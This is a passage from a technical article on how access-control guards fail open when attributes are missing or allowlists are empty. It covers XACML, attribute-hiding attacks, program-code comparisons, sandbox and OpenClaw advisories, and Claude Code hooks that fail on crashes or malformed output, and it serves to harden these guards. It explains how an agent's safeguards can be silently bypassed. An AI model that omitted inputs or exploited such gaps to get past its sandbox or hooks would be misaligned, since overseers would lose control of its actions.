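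| Where the Deny rule tests the amount | `MustBePresent` false | `MustBePresent` true |
|---|---|---|
| In its target | Rule is NotApplicable, policy returns Permit | Both are Indeterminate |
| In its condition, with `any-of` ("some amount is above 500") | Rule is NotApplicable, policy returns Permit | Both are Indeterminate |
| In its condition, with `one-and-only` ("the amount is above 500") | Both are Indeterminate | Both are Indeterminate |

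The function `one-and-only` returns the value in a bag if there is exactly one, and Indeterminate otherwise, so it detects a missing amount even with the flag off, and also catches a request with two. In a granting rule, `all-of` can permit a request with no amount. The condition "every amount is at most 500" is true for an empty bag, so the engine permits the refund.

Malformed values cause fewer surprises than missing ones. OASIS specifies that converting a string such as `"$2,400"` to an integer returns Indeterminate, whereas in Rego the result is undefined by default.

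### How deny-overrides and permit-overrides treat an error

An error in a Deny rule is more serious than an error in a Permit rule, and XACML 3.0 keeps track of which one occurred. While combining results, the engine labels each Indeterminate with the decisions that could have come out if the error hadn't happened:

- Indeterminate{D} could have been Deny but not Permit.
- Indeterminate{P} could have been Permit but not Deny.
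- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

A Deny rule that fails gives Indeterminate{D}, and a Permit rule that fails gives Indeterminate{P}. The deny-overrides algorithm then goes through this list and returns the first result that fits:

1. Some rule returned Deny: Deny.
2. Some result is Indeterminate{DP}: Indeterminate{DP}.
3. Some result is Indeterminate{D}, and another is Permit or Indeterminate{P}: Indeterminate{DP}.
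4. Some result is Indeterminate{D}: Indeterminate{D}.
5. Some rule returned Permit: Permit.
6. Some result is Indeterminate{P}: Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise: NotApplicable.

Permit-overrides has the same list with Permit and Deny exchanged throughout.

If the Deny rule reads the amount with `MustBePresent` set to true, it returns Indeterminate{D} for the refund with no amount, while the broad rule returns Permit. Under deny-overrides, no rule returned Deny and no result is Indeterminate{DP}, so the engine reaches the third step, where an Indeterminate{D} and a Permit combine into Indeterminate{DP}. The {DP} label is internal to the engine, so the caller receives a plain Indeterminate, whereas Cedar would have returned Allow.

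The order of the list also protects availability. If one Permit rule fails and another succeeds, deny-overrides reaches the fifth step and returns Permit, because the failed rule could only have granted access that the other rule already grants.

XACML has other algorithms, and the choice of algorithm matters as much as the rules. The next table shows the results of applying several of them to the same two rules.

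| Combining algorithm | Amount is 2,400 | Amount is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, with the Deny rule first | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-overrides, inside a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit | Deny | Deny |

Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does and Deny in every other case. On these two rules, it makes the limit ineffective despite its cautious-sounding name, because the broad rule always returns Permit. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy structure, where it guarantees a definite answer. There it turns the inner policy's Indeterminate into Deny. This is the only combination in the table that refuses a missing amount whatever the caller does.

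Permit-unless-deny also guarantees a definite answer, but it grants access whenever there is doubt. A test with an amount of 2,400 wouldn't distinguish it from deny-overrides.

Older XACML policies may still use legacy combining algorithms, which OASIS keeps for compatibility. These handle errors in rules and policies differently. Legacy deny-overrides returns Indeterminate if a Deny rule fails inside a policy, but Deny if a whole policy fails inside a policy set. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) lists inconsistencies between rule-combining and policy-combining algorithms as a known shortcoming of XACML, and proposes replacing the algorithms while keeping the rest of the architecture. The 3.0 versions of deny-overrides and permit-overrides work the same way for rules and policies.

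### Deny-biased and permit-biased callers

When the engine returns Indeterminate, the refund's fate is up to the caller. OASIS defines three kinds.

| Decision | Base caller | Deny-biased caller | Permit-biased caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Runs the action | Runs the action | Runs the action |
| Deny | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | Stops it | Runs the action |
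| Indeterminate | Undefined | Stops it | Runs the action |

A permit-biased caller pays the $2,400 even though the engine preserved the error. These terms also describe products unrelated to XACML. For example, Arcjet's direct client is permit-biased on a missing input, while its ready-made wrappers are deny-biased.

The base caller may be the most dangerous of the three, because the standard has no rule for how it should handle the last two rows. OASIS's advice is also inconsistent, since its security notes say a caller must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but the section they refer to defines the permit-biased caller and leaves the base caller's behaviour open. A team that writes a caller for XACML should specify that it is deny-biased rather than rely on the standard to imply it.

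A decision can also come with obligations, which are tasks the caller must carry out, such as writing a log entry. Under the standard, a permit-biased caller shall then deny access "only if it understands, and it can and will discharge those obligations". Read literally, this rule means that a Deny would not stop the action if it came with an obligation the caller didn't understand.

OASIS strongly discourages treating NotApplicable as permission except in closed environments, although it notes that many web servers do this. When NotApplicable is treated as permission, the policy's patterns must recognize every form in which an application might write the same address. If they miss one, a rule that should block the request doesn't match, the result is NotApplicable, and the request is allowed.

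When a required attribute is missing, XACML also gives the caller an option besides paying or refusing. The engine can return a status code for the missing attribute and list the attributes it needs, and the caller may look them up and resubmit the request. In the refund example, the caller could fill in the order total and get a proper decision on the $2,400. The engine must never list an attribute that the request already contained, so the exchange can't go on forever. OASIS advises returning the list only where it wouldn't help an intruder, since it reveals what the policy checks.

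### When the requester decides what is missing

An attribute can be missing by accident or through ordinary use, but a requester might also leave one out on purpose. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access "unless the subject is a credit risk". If the engine has no credit information about the person, it permits access, and the person may be able to use privacy settings to withhold that information.

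Crampton and Morisset (2011) called this an attribute-hiding attack in *PTaCL* and believed they were the first to identify it. Earlier methods for handling failed evaluations were designed to reach a decision anyway, on the assumption that a hardware, software or network fault had caused the failure. That makes less sense if the requester can cause the failure and benefits from it.

A simple property rules out any benefit. Treat a request as a set of facts, each consisting of a name and a value. Let *q* be the full request and *q′* the same request with some facts removed. The property is that adding information can only widen access:

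> If the guard permits *q′*, it also permits *q*.

The proof that withholding then gains nothing takes three steps:

1. Suppose the guard refuses the full request *q*.
2. Suppose the requester removes some facts, and the guard permits the resulting *q′*.
3. By the property, the guard also permits *q*, which contradicts the first step.

So no refusal can become a permission through withholding. This type of property is called monotonicity.

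The proof follows directly from the property, so the practical task is to write guards that have it. A guard has this property if it consists only of granting rules, and each rule only tests whether the request contains certain facts, with the tests joined by AND and OR. Every fact in *q′* is also in *q*, so any test or combination of tests that succeeds on *q′* also succeeds on *q*. The rule that permitted *q′* therefore permits *q* as well. "Permit if the request contains an amount of at most 500" is a rule of this kind.

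A blocking rule breaks the property. Take the broad grant with a Deny for amounts above $500, evaluated so that the Deny doesn't apply when the amount is absent:

| Request | Broad grant | Blocking rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = {action: refund, amount: 2,400} | Permits | Applies | Refused |
| *q′* = {action: refund} | Permits | Does not apply | Permitted |

The guard refuses *q* but permits *q′*, so removing a fact can turn a refusal into a permit. Granting rules can have the same problem when they use negation or "every item" conditions. For example, "permit if the customer is not flagged" and "permit if every item is returnable" are both easier to satisfy when fewer facts are present.

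In the IAM table, every cell marked "fails open" violates this property, and so do the two `Null` cells marked "as written". For example, an Allow that uses `IfExists` grants access when the key is absent but not when it is present with the wrong value. The cells where an absent key leads to a refusal all satisfy the property.

Monotonicity does not protect against false facts. If the agent's call contained two amounts, 450 and 2,400, the rule that looks for an amount of at most 500 would permit it. The function `one-and-only` refuses that call, but it breaks monotonicity, because adding a second amount now narrows access. Refusing the call is still better here, since a request with two amounts is almost certainly wrong.

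OASIS advises avoiding such negative rules where possible. In its example, all vice presidents may see unpublished financial data except Joe, a ceremonial vice president who can be indiscreet. OASIS would divide the title into two groups, "Vice President" and "Ceremonial Vice President", and grant access to the first. Joe then gains nothing by concealing his group, because he would need to show membership of a group he isn't in.

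### Keeping every decision that was possible

A company can't always remove its blocking rules. PTaCL, a policy language by Crampton and Morisset, keeps them and changes how the engine handles a missing attribute. A condition in PTaCL can match, not match, or have a missing attribute. If the attribute is missing, the engine works out what the rule would return with a match and without one, and carries both answers forward as a set. It permits the request only if the final set contains nothing but Permit.

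For the refund with no amount, and with the results combined so that Deny wins, this gives:

1. The broad rule returns {Permit}.
2. The blocking rule would return Deny if the amount were above 500 and would not apply otherwise, so it returns {Deny, NotApplicable}.
3. Permit combined with Deny is Deny, and Permit combined with NotApplicable is Permit, so the policy returns {Permit, Deny}.
4. The set contains more than Permit, so the guard refuses.

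A refund of $450 yields {Permit}, so it goes through. The set {Permit, Deny} carries the same information as XACML's Indeterminate{DP}. The main difference is that PTaCL treats every missing attribute this way unless the policy author marks it as optional, while XACML does so only if the policy author turns on `MustBePresent` or uses a function that rejects an empty bag.

Crampton and Morisset proved that withholding facts doesn't help under this scheme, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. They showed that the set of decisions for the full request always lies within the set for the partial request, as long as removing facts can only turn a condition's result into "missing". If the guard permits the partial request, its set is {Permit}. The set for the full request lies within {Permit} and isn't empty, so it is also {Permit}, and the guard would have permitted the full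 request too.

Marking an attribute as optional violates the theorem's condition, because the engine then treats a missing attribute as one that doesn't match. Attributes with several values also violate it, as in Crampton and Morisset's example, where company A lets its staff see a confidential file unless they also work for its competitor, B.

| Employers in the request | Decision |
|---|---|
| A and B | Refused |
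| A, because the person works only for A | Permitted |
| A, because the person has withheld B | Permitted |
| None | Should be refused |

PTaCL catches the last case because the employer is missing. It can't catch the third, because the request still names an employer and the test for B doesn't match. No other language could either, because the second and third requests are identical, so every policy must give them the same answer.

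Crampton and Morisset propose two fixes. The company can fetch employers from a server that returns either all of a person's employers or none, which restores the theorem. Or it can restrict how policy authors combine rules, so that a blocking rule that doesn't apply also prevents a Permit. Any partial request that the guard permits would then still be permitted in full. But the restricted policy would also refuse the honest employee in the example, so the company would have to rewrite it. A third option is to require a positive fact, such as a signed statement that the person works for no competitor, which is the same fix as requiring `flagged == false` in Rego.

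Carrying sets of possible decisions forward can also cause a system to refuse requests it should permit. Suppose the shop permits refunds of up to $500, and permits larger ones with a supervisor's approval. A request arrives with the approval but no amount. Whatever the amount is, one of the two rules permits it. PTaCL evaluates each rule separately and gets {Permit, NotApplicable} for both, so its combined result includes the possibility that neither applies. SQL has the same problem when `amount` is null, because it evaluates `amount > 500 OR amount <= 500` to unknown.

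An engine can avoid this by evaluating the whole policy with each value the missing attribute could have and permitting the request only if every version passes. For the amount, one value on each side of $500 is enough. But the number of evaluations grows quickly with more missing attributes, and ten missing yes-or-no attributes require 1,024.

None of this has replaced the simpler engines. Morisset, Willemse and Zannone (2019) wrote in *A framework for the extended evaluation of ABAC policies* that several studies had found the standard handling of missing information flawed and open to attribute hiding, including in systems based on XACML. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is the general term for systems that decide access from facts about a request rather than from a list of users.

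A shop with an ordinary engine can get much of the benefit by looking up the facts itself instead of accepting them from the requester. The code that calls the engine can fetch the order total and the customer's record from the shop's own database and refuse the request if either lookup fails. The agent then can't control whether the amount reaches the guard.

That protection can fail for multi-factor authentication (MFA). AWS assembles the request context, so users cannot delete the MFA key from it. But they can choose whether to sign a request with temporary credentials or a long-term access key, and that choice determines whether the MFA key is present.

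## Empty allowlists and missing values in program code

Many guards don't use a policy engine. The shop could write its refund limit as an `if` statement in the program that runs the agent's tools. The effect of a missing amount would then depend on the programming language.

### The refund guard in four languages

In JavaScript, reading a missing field gives `undefined`. Comparing `undefined` with 500 converts it to `NaN` ("not a number"). Every size comparison with `NaN` is false, so when `amount` is `undefined`, `amount > 500` and `amount <= 500` are both false. `null` and the empty string convert to zero, which makes `amount <= 500` true.

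Python raises an error when the amount is missing. `request["amount"]` fails because the key doesn't exist. `request.get("amount")` returns `None`, Python's null, but comparing `None` with a number using `<` or `>` also fails.

C# has number types that can also hold null, and comparing such a null with 500 gives false. Go programs usually copy a JSON request into a structure with a fixed type for each field. If the amount is missing or null, an ordinary number field keeps its starting value of zero.

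| Language and amount | `amount > 500` | `amount <= 500` | Blocking rule | Granting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, absent or `"$2,400"` | false | false | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| JavaScript, null or `""` | false | true | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| C#, absent or null | false | false | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| Go, absent or null | false | true | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
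| Python, any of the four | error | error | Depends on the error handling | Depends on the error handling |

Go's decoder reports an error for `"$2,400"` but leaves the field at zero. If the program ignores the error, the granting rule permits the refund.

Python looks like the safest of the four, because an error that nothing catches ends the function before it reaches the payment. Programs that have to keep running tend to catch errors, though:

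```python
try:
    if request["amount"] > 500:
        return refuse(request)
except Exception:
    log("limit check failed")

pay(request)
```

When the amount is missing, this program writes a line in the log and pays $2,400. Moving `pay(request)` inside the `try`, after the comparison, would fix it.

Programmers also remove the error by changing the condition. `if amount and amount > 500` doesn't raise an error for `None`, because Python treats `None` as false and skips the comparison. `request.get("amount", 0) > 500` replaces the missing amount with zero, like the faulty `COALESCE` in SQL. In JavaScript, if a request has no `refund` object, `request.refund.amount` raises an error, but `request.refund?.amount` gives `undefined`, and the blocking rule no longer applies. Each of these edits stops the crash but lets requests with a missing amount pass the check without an error.

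TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, can report such a comparison before the program runs if the type says that the amount may be undefined. But the types are gone by the time a request arrives. If the type declares the amount as a required number and the agent omits it anyway, the comparison still gives false, much as a valid Cedar policy can still receive a request that doesn't match its schema. A granting rule with a type test handles all four conditions:

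```js
if (typeof amount === "number" && amount <= 500) pay(request);
else refuse(request);
```

### Lists that apply only when they have entries

Suppose the shop pays automatic refunds only to approved customers. The obvious check, `approved.includes(customer)`, is false for everyone when the list is empty, so the guard would refuse every refund. Then a developer makes the list optional, for shops that don't want one:

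```js
if (approved.length > 0 && !approved.includes(customer)) refuse(request);
```

An empty allowlist now means no restriction. The developer wrote this result into the code, and neither vacuous truth nor any other convention of logic requires it.

| `approved` | Customers who can get a refund |
|---|---|
| `[17, 42]` | 17 and 42 |
| `[17]` | 17 |
| `[]` | Everyone |

Removing an entry from the list narrows access, but removing the last one gives access to everyone. An employee who clears the list to stop automatic refunds during a fraud investigation would instead allow them for everyone. The list can also end up empty without anyone editing it, for example if the program fills it from a database query that returns no rows.

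This mistake is easy to make because common shortcuts treat a missing list and an empty one alike. In Python, the condition in `if approved:` is false for both. In JavaScript, `settings.approved ?? []` replaces a missing list with an empty one, so later code that uses the result can't distinguish the two. Go's `omitempty` option leaves out an empty list when a program saves a structure as JSON, so a list that someone deliberately emptied is missing when the program next reads the file.

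### CVE-2025-66479 in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs commands inside this sandbox. The `allowedDomains` setting lists the sites those commands may contact. *CVE-2025-66479*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, reports that the documentation described an empty list as blocking all network access.

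One network sandbox blocked nothing when its policy configured no allowed domains. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a copy of the public advisory, states that the software "did not properly enforce a network sandbox" in this case. The fault affected every version before 0.0.16. GitLab credits the developer bendrucker with reporting it.

Miggo traces the fault to one line:

```js
const needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0
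```

The sandbox routes traffic to permitted sites through a proxy, a program that checks each connection against the list. If no sites are permitted, no proxy is needed, and the line of code correctly sets a value to indicate this. But the program also used that value to decide whether to restrict the network at all. The fix bases that decision on a separate variable, which is true whenever any network configuration exists.

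| Network configuration | Proxy needed | Restriction needed | Before 0.0.16 | From 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Open | Open |
| `allowedDomains: []` | No | Yes | Open | Blocked |
| `allowedDomains: ["example.com"]` | Yes | Yes | Only example.com | Only example.com |

A test with one permitted domain would have passed before and after the repair.

The official scores are low on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. GitLab gives 2.3 under version 3.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 1.8 under version 4.0. GitLab's score assumes that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine and that little confidential data would leak. The second assumption is doubtful for a coding agent, because it often works in folders that hold source code and passwords, and someone who chose an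 empty list probably did so because the data mattered.

Aonan Guan, a security researcher who later found a different flaw in the same sandbox, objected to how Anthropic disclosed this one. He pointed out in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that the CVE, the vulnerability's public identifier, named only the library, and that Claude Code's users received no warning. He argued that a team with the empty list in production between October 20 and November 26, 2025 "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". Anthropic's reply to SecurityWeek addressed only the later flaw.

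Guan has a point, because this kind of fault produces no symptom. Commands run normally even when they can reach the internet and shouldn't. Most Claude Code users would not recognise the library's name in an advisory, so they would have learned of the fault only by trying to open a connection that the sandbox should have blocked.

### Three OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw connects an agent to chat services through plugins, so anyone whose message passes the access check can use the agent and its tools. The `dmPolicy` setting controls direct messages. Under `allowlist`, only listed senders may reach the agent. Under `pairing`, an unknown sender must first get approval. In March 2026, the project published three advisories about empty allowlists.

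GitHub's *GHSA-GW85-XP4Q-5GP9* (2026) describes a fault in OpenClaw's plugin for Synology Chat. The policy defaulted to `allowlist`, but the function that checked the list treated an empty or unset `allowedUserIds` as permission for everyone. If an owner installed the plugin and never filled in the list, it accepted any sender on the Synology system. The fault affected versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23 and was fixed in 2026.2.24.

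BlueBubbles, a plugin that relays Apple messages, had the same fault in a function that it shared with other code. According to GitHub's *GHSA-JWF4-8WF4-JF2M* (2026), the function returned true for an empty list, so unknown senders got past both `allowlist` and `pairing`. The repair in OpenClaw's *fix(security): fail closed parsed chat allowlist* changes one word:

```diff
 if (allowFrom.length === 0) {
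-  return true;
+  return false;
 }
```

An owner who wants to admit everybody can still write `"*"` in the list.

Whoever wrote the old tests had noticed this fault but took it for a rule. A comment read "empty allowFrom = allow all" and explained that a pairing test therefore needed a list containing some other number. OpenClaw deleted the comment and added tests with an empty list for direct messages, message reactions and the shared function itself.

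Version 2026.2.22 included the BlueBubbles fix and was also the first version with the Synology fault. Correcting the shared function did not fix a plugin that used a different helper with its own rule for empty lists.

GitHub's *GHSA-PW7H-9G6P-C378* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-35649, describes a less drastic misreading involving Tlon, another messaging service. When the program reconciled its settings, it treated an explicit empty list as unset. Suppose the configuration file names three people and the owner later revokes their access by saving an empty list. The program goes back to the older list, so those three people can reach the agent again, though strangers still can't.

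OpenClaw fixed this in 2026.3.22, but separate code that migrated settings at startup had the same flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc* (2026), this code could restore revoked settings from the file after a restart in versions up to 2026.3.28. An owner who had upgraded to 2026.3.22 could therefore still lose a revocation by restarting the program. The fix for the migration code came in 2026.3.31.

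### How serious the faults were

The project rated these faults lower than most outside assessors did.

| Plugin | Project's rating | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Synology Chat | Medium | 4.3 medium (GitLab), 8.6 high (VulnCheck), 9.8 critical (NIST) |
| BlueBubbles | 5.3 medium | 6.3 medium (VulnCheck), 9.8 critical (CVE Reports) |
| Tlon | Low | 6.3 medium (VulnCheck) |

The Synology scores all use CVSS 3.1 but differ because they rest on different assumptions about the attack. GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026) scores the flaw as requiring some privileges and allowing only slight damage. NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2026-31998* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, records two scores, one from the security company VulnCheck and one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both assume that the attacker needs no privileges. VulnCheck expects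 serious damage only to the integrity of data, while NIST also expects serious damage to confidentiality and availability.

OSV's *GHSA-jwf4-8wf4-jf2m* (2026) lists the project's score for BlueBubbles, and NVD's *CVE-2026-22170 Detail* lists VulnCheck's. The project argued that the plugin is optional and that a typical owner's Apple account is not widely reachable. CVE Reports' *GHSA-JWF4-8WF4-JF2M* (2026) instead stressed that any stranger could interact with the assistant and perhaps trigger sensitive actions. The project acknowledged in its advisory that the risk rises if the account is public or the agent's tools have broad permissions.

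That concession matters more than any of the numbers. A message to an agent with no tools only gets a reply, but the same message to an agent with a refund tool might cost $2,400, so a single score can't describe both cases. Owners should check what their agent can do before deciding how urgent an upgrade is.

The Tlon ratings differ only in the privileges they assume an attacker needs. OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* (2026), which carries VulnCheck's score, assumes none, while the project assumes a few. VulnCheck's assumption seems better, because the people who benefit from the fault are those whose access the owner has just withdrawn.

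These records and the one for sandbox-runtime are filed under labels such as "Protection Mechanism Failure" and "Incorrect Authorization", and none is filed under CWE-636, the catalogue entry for failing open. A count of CWE-636 vulnerabilities will therefore miss many guards that failed open.

### Not configured, nobody and everybody

A plain list can be empty in only one way, but its author may mean that nobody should have access, that everybody should, or that access hasn't been considered yet. Products differ in which of these meanings they give an empty list.

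OpenClaw uses both conventions. After the repairs, an empty list of senders admits nobody, but an empty list of websites does not restrict which sites the program may fetch files from. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): clarify URL allowlist semantics* confirms this and tells owners to set `allowUrl: false` to prevent all fetching. The choice is deliberate, documented and tested, and for some images fetching is off unless the owner turns it on. However, the program discards blank entries before checking the list, which is risky because a list whose only entry is a blank left by an unfilled template permits every site.

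*Proxy domains*, from the agent-hosting company Blaxel, describes a setting called `allowedDomains`, a name sandbox-runtime also uses. In Blaxel, an empty list allows every domain that another list doesn't forbid. A developer who copied `allowedDomains: []` from one product to the other would get the opposite result.

The usual argument for the permissive reading is compatibility. According to htekdev's *Network Sandboxing*, the documentation for a small agent tool, scripts may reach any host if the network section is missing or its domain list is empty, so that upgrades don't break configurations written before the sandbox existed. This is a fair reason to allow every host when the section is missing, but not when the list is empty, because a configuration written before the setting existed can't contain an empty list for it.

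E2B's *Internet access* distinguishes a missing list from an empty one. E2B hosts sandboxes for agents. When a sandbox filters traffic by domain, its `dnsServers` setting determines which servers may look up names. Omitting the setting allows Google's public server, a list allows the listed servers, and an empty list allows none. This works if every program that reads or saves the setting preserves the difference between missing and empty, which Go's `omitempty` would not do.

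A sturdier approach is to give each meaning a name. In TypeScript, the shop's setting for approved customers could have this type:

```ts
type Access =
  | { mode: "not configured" }
  | { mode: "nobody" }
  | { mode: "everybody" }
  | { mode: "listed"; ids: [string, ...string[]] };

function permits(access: Access, id: string): boolean {
  switch (access.mode) {
    case "everybody": return true;
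    case "listed":    return access.ids.includes(id);
    default:          return false;
  }
}
```

The type `[string, ...string[]]` describes a list with at least one entry, so the compiler rejects an empty list written in the code. The function does not depend on the length of a list. It permits access in two named cases and refuses it in all others, including when a settings file contains a misspelled mode.

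"Not configured" and "nobody" both lead to a refusal here, but they need separate names for the sake of code that combines settings. The Tlon revocation would have survived this line:

```ts
const effective = saved.mode === "not configured" ? fromFile : saved;
```

If the owner saves "nobody", the program keeps that setting. It falls back to the file only if the owner never chose a setting. The separate name also lets the program notify a new owner that the list still needs filling in. Without that notice, the owner would see only an agent that ignores everyone.

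TypeScript's types don't check a file that the program reads while running, so the code that loads the setting has to do the sorting:

| In the settings file | Loaded as |
|---|---|
| Field absent | Not configured |
| `[]` or `"nobody"` | Nobody |
| `"everybody"` | Everybody |
| `["17", "42"]` | Listed |
| `null`, `[""]` or anything else | An error, and the program does not start |

Rejecting `[""]` matters because splitting an empty string on commas gives a list with one blank entry in both JavaScript and Python. A program that accepted that entry as a customer number would approve any request with a blank customer number.

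Refusing everyone until the owner configures the allowlist is safe but gives new users a poor first impression, so developers are tempted to treat an unconfigured list as allowing everyone. Docker's *Policies* describes an alternative, used in its agent sandboxes. Docker blocks outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows it, but supplies a policy named Balanced that already allows AI providers, package managers and code hosts. New users can start working right away, and sites not on the list stay blocked.

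## Coding-agent hooks that crash, time out or return invalid output

An `if` statement runs in the same program as the action it guards, so an uncaught error stops both. Coding agents often run the check separately in a hook, which is a script or service that the agent program calls at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. If the hook crashes, the agent program keeps running and needs a rule for what to do without a result. Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the action continue by default.

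### What the agent program and the hook exchange

Suppose the shop's refund tool reaches Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, on a server named `shop`. The tool's full name is then `mcp__shop__refund`. Before each call, Claude Code compares that name with each hook's matcher, a pattern that selects tools. If they match, it starts the hook's script and passes it a description of the call in JSON:

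```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "mcp__shop__refund",
  "tool_input": { "orderId": "12345", "amount": 450 }
}
```

The script passes its result to Claude Code through its exit code, the number every program returns when it ends, and its printed output. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* as of November 2026, exit code 2 blocks the call. A script can instead exit with 0 and print a JSON object with a decision, such as `"deny"` or `"allow"`. The table shows what Claude Code does for each combination of exit code and output when the script runs before a tool call.

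| The script prints | Exit code 0 | Exit code 2 | Any other exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid JSON object | The JSON decides | Call blocked | The JSON decides |
| JSON that is malformed or has the wrong structure | Call continues | Call blocked | Call continues |
| Plain text or nothing | Call continues | Call blocked | Call continues |

A crash therefore lets the call continue unless the script exits with code 2 or has already printed a valid denial. This means Claude Code treats every hook as a blocking rule, even if the script's own logic is a granting rule.

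Here is the refund limit as a Python hook:

```python
call = json.load(sys.stdin)
if call["tool_input"]["amount"] > 500:
    print("Refunds above $500 need approval", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

When the agent omits the amount, Python raises an error and exits with code 1, and Claude Code continues with the refund. Anthropic warns about this because 1 is the usual Unix code for failure and many programmers would expect it to block.

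### What happens after a hook fails

Continuing does not mean approving. Anthropic specifies that the call goes on to the normal permission flow, in which Claude Code applies the user's permission rules and asks the user where necessary. The effect of a failed hook depends on what else is in place:

| What else applies to the refund tool | The refund after the hook fails |
|---|---|
| A deny rule | Claude Code blocks it |
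| No rule, so Claude Code asks the user | The user decides |
| No rule, in a script with nobody to ask | Claude Code denies it |
| An allow rule, or a session that skips permission prompts | It proceeds |
| Another hook that returns `"allow"` | It proceeds without a prompt, unless a deny or ask rule applies |

The last row resembles a skipped `forbid` in Cedar. When several hooks match, Claude Code applies their most restrictive decision. A crashed hook returns no decision, so another hook's `"allow"` can take effect.

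A failed hook does the most harm when users skip permission prompts. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* points out that a hook's denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which is a good reason to use hooks for rules that users shouldn't be able to switch off. But someone who turns off the prompts because a hook guards the refund tool has no second check when the hook fails. With an ask rule for the tool, a person would still have to decide in an ordinary session. For a firm allow or deny, Anthropic recommends the permission system over hooks, because the filter that selects which shell commands reach a hook is only "best-effort".

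### Where the answer can go missing in Claude Code

The hook may never run. A matcher of `mcp__shop`, for example, covers none of the tools on the shop's server, because Claude Code compares a plain name exactly and no tool has that name. The matcher has to be `mcp__shop__.*`. If the shop later packages the server in a plugin, the tools get longer names and the old matcher stops matching. Anthropic's cloud sessions also don't read a developer's personal settings file, so hooks defined there don't run. Claude Code doesn't count any of these cases as a failure, so it reports nothing.

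Claude Code handles unclear matches more cautiously for shell commands. A hook can have an `if` condition that limits it to certain commands, such as `rm`. When Claude Code can't determine which commands a line will run, it runs the hook anyway.

If the hook matches but its script has moved, the outcome depends on the program that runs the script. A shell that can't find the script exits with a code like 127 and Node.js exits with 1, so the call continues. Python exits with 2 when it can't open the script file, so a missing Python hook blocks the call by accident. Claude Code shows a notice in the transcript when a hook fails this way, and Anthropic tells users to watch for it the first time they run a policy hook.

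By default, if a hook that runs before a tool call takes longer than 600 seconds, Claude Code cancels the hook, discards anything it printed and continues. The limit is 30 seconds for hooks that check a user's prompt, and if the check times out, the prompt still reaches the model.

Claude Code can ignore a hook's denial if the output is incorrectly formatted. It reads the output as JSON only if the script prints one JSON object and nothing else. On some computers, the shell prints a greeting such as "Shell ready on arm64" before the hook's denial. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the denial. The transcript shows no error because the script exited with 0. Claude Code also ignores the denial if `permissionDecision` is at the top level of the JSON instead of inside `hookSpecificOutput`. It drops the misplaced field and records this only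 in the debug log.

A hook can also return the wrong exit code. A shell script returns the code of its last command, so a hook that runs a policy check and then uploads statistics will return the upload's code. If the check exits with 2 and the upload succeeds, the hook exits with 0. Anthropic's example avoids this by adding `|| exit $?` after the check, which makes the script stop and return the check's code if the check fails. A denial can also be lost when a script hands the decision to a background process, because Claude Code stops reading shortly after the script exits and a denial that arrives later has no effect.

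Hooks can also be web services. Claude Code posts the same JSON to an address and reads the decision from the reply. It treats a reply with status 403 ("Forbidden"), the usual way for a web service to refuse a request, as a failed hook and continues. To block the refund, the service has to return a status code in the 200s with a denial in the body.

An empty value can cause the same failure. A hook may take a password from an environment variable and send it in a header, but Claude Code can read only the variables that the hook's author has listed. If the author omits one, Claude Code substitutes an empty string. A well-built policy service will then reject the request because it has no valid password. That rejection counts as an error, so the refund continues and the guard as a whole fails open, even though the service rejected the request.

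### The `onFailure` setting

Since version 2.1.295, the author of a hook can tell Claude Code to block the action when the hook fails:

```json
{
  "type": "command",
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/refund_limit.py"],
  "onFailure": "block"
}
```

With this setting, the Python hook stops a refund with no amount, because its crash now blocks the call. Anthropic counts each of these as a failure:

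- The script can't start.
- It exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed JSON that allows the action.
- It reaches its time limit.
- It prints malformed JSON, or JSON with the wrong structure.
- For a web service, the connection fails, the status code is outside the 200s, or the body is neither empty nor a JSON object.

Plain text from a script is not on the list, so even with the setting on, a denial is ignored if a shell greeting is printed before it. An empty reply from a web service also counts as success. A script can avoid the greeting problem by blocking with exit code 2, which Claude Code obeys regardless of what the script printed.

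The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background, because the action has already happened. It also has no effect on four events that occur when an agent is about to stop, go idle or mark a task as complete. Blocking at those points sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic reasons that Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. Anthropic also doesn't list the setting for hooks that call an MCP tool. If that tool's server is disconnected or returns an error, Claude Code continues, so a refund limit belongs in a script or a web service instead.

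On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a Unix-style shell that comes with Git for Windows, a failed hook written as a shell command blocks the tool call even when `onFailure` is unset. After someone installs Git for Windows, the same failure lets the call continue, so a team could test its guard on a new Windows computer, see it fail closed, and later lose that protection without changing the hook. Setting `"onFailure": "block"` explicitly blocks the call whether or not Git Bash is installed.

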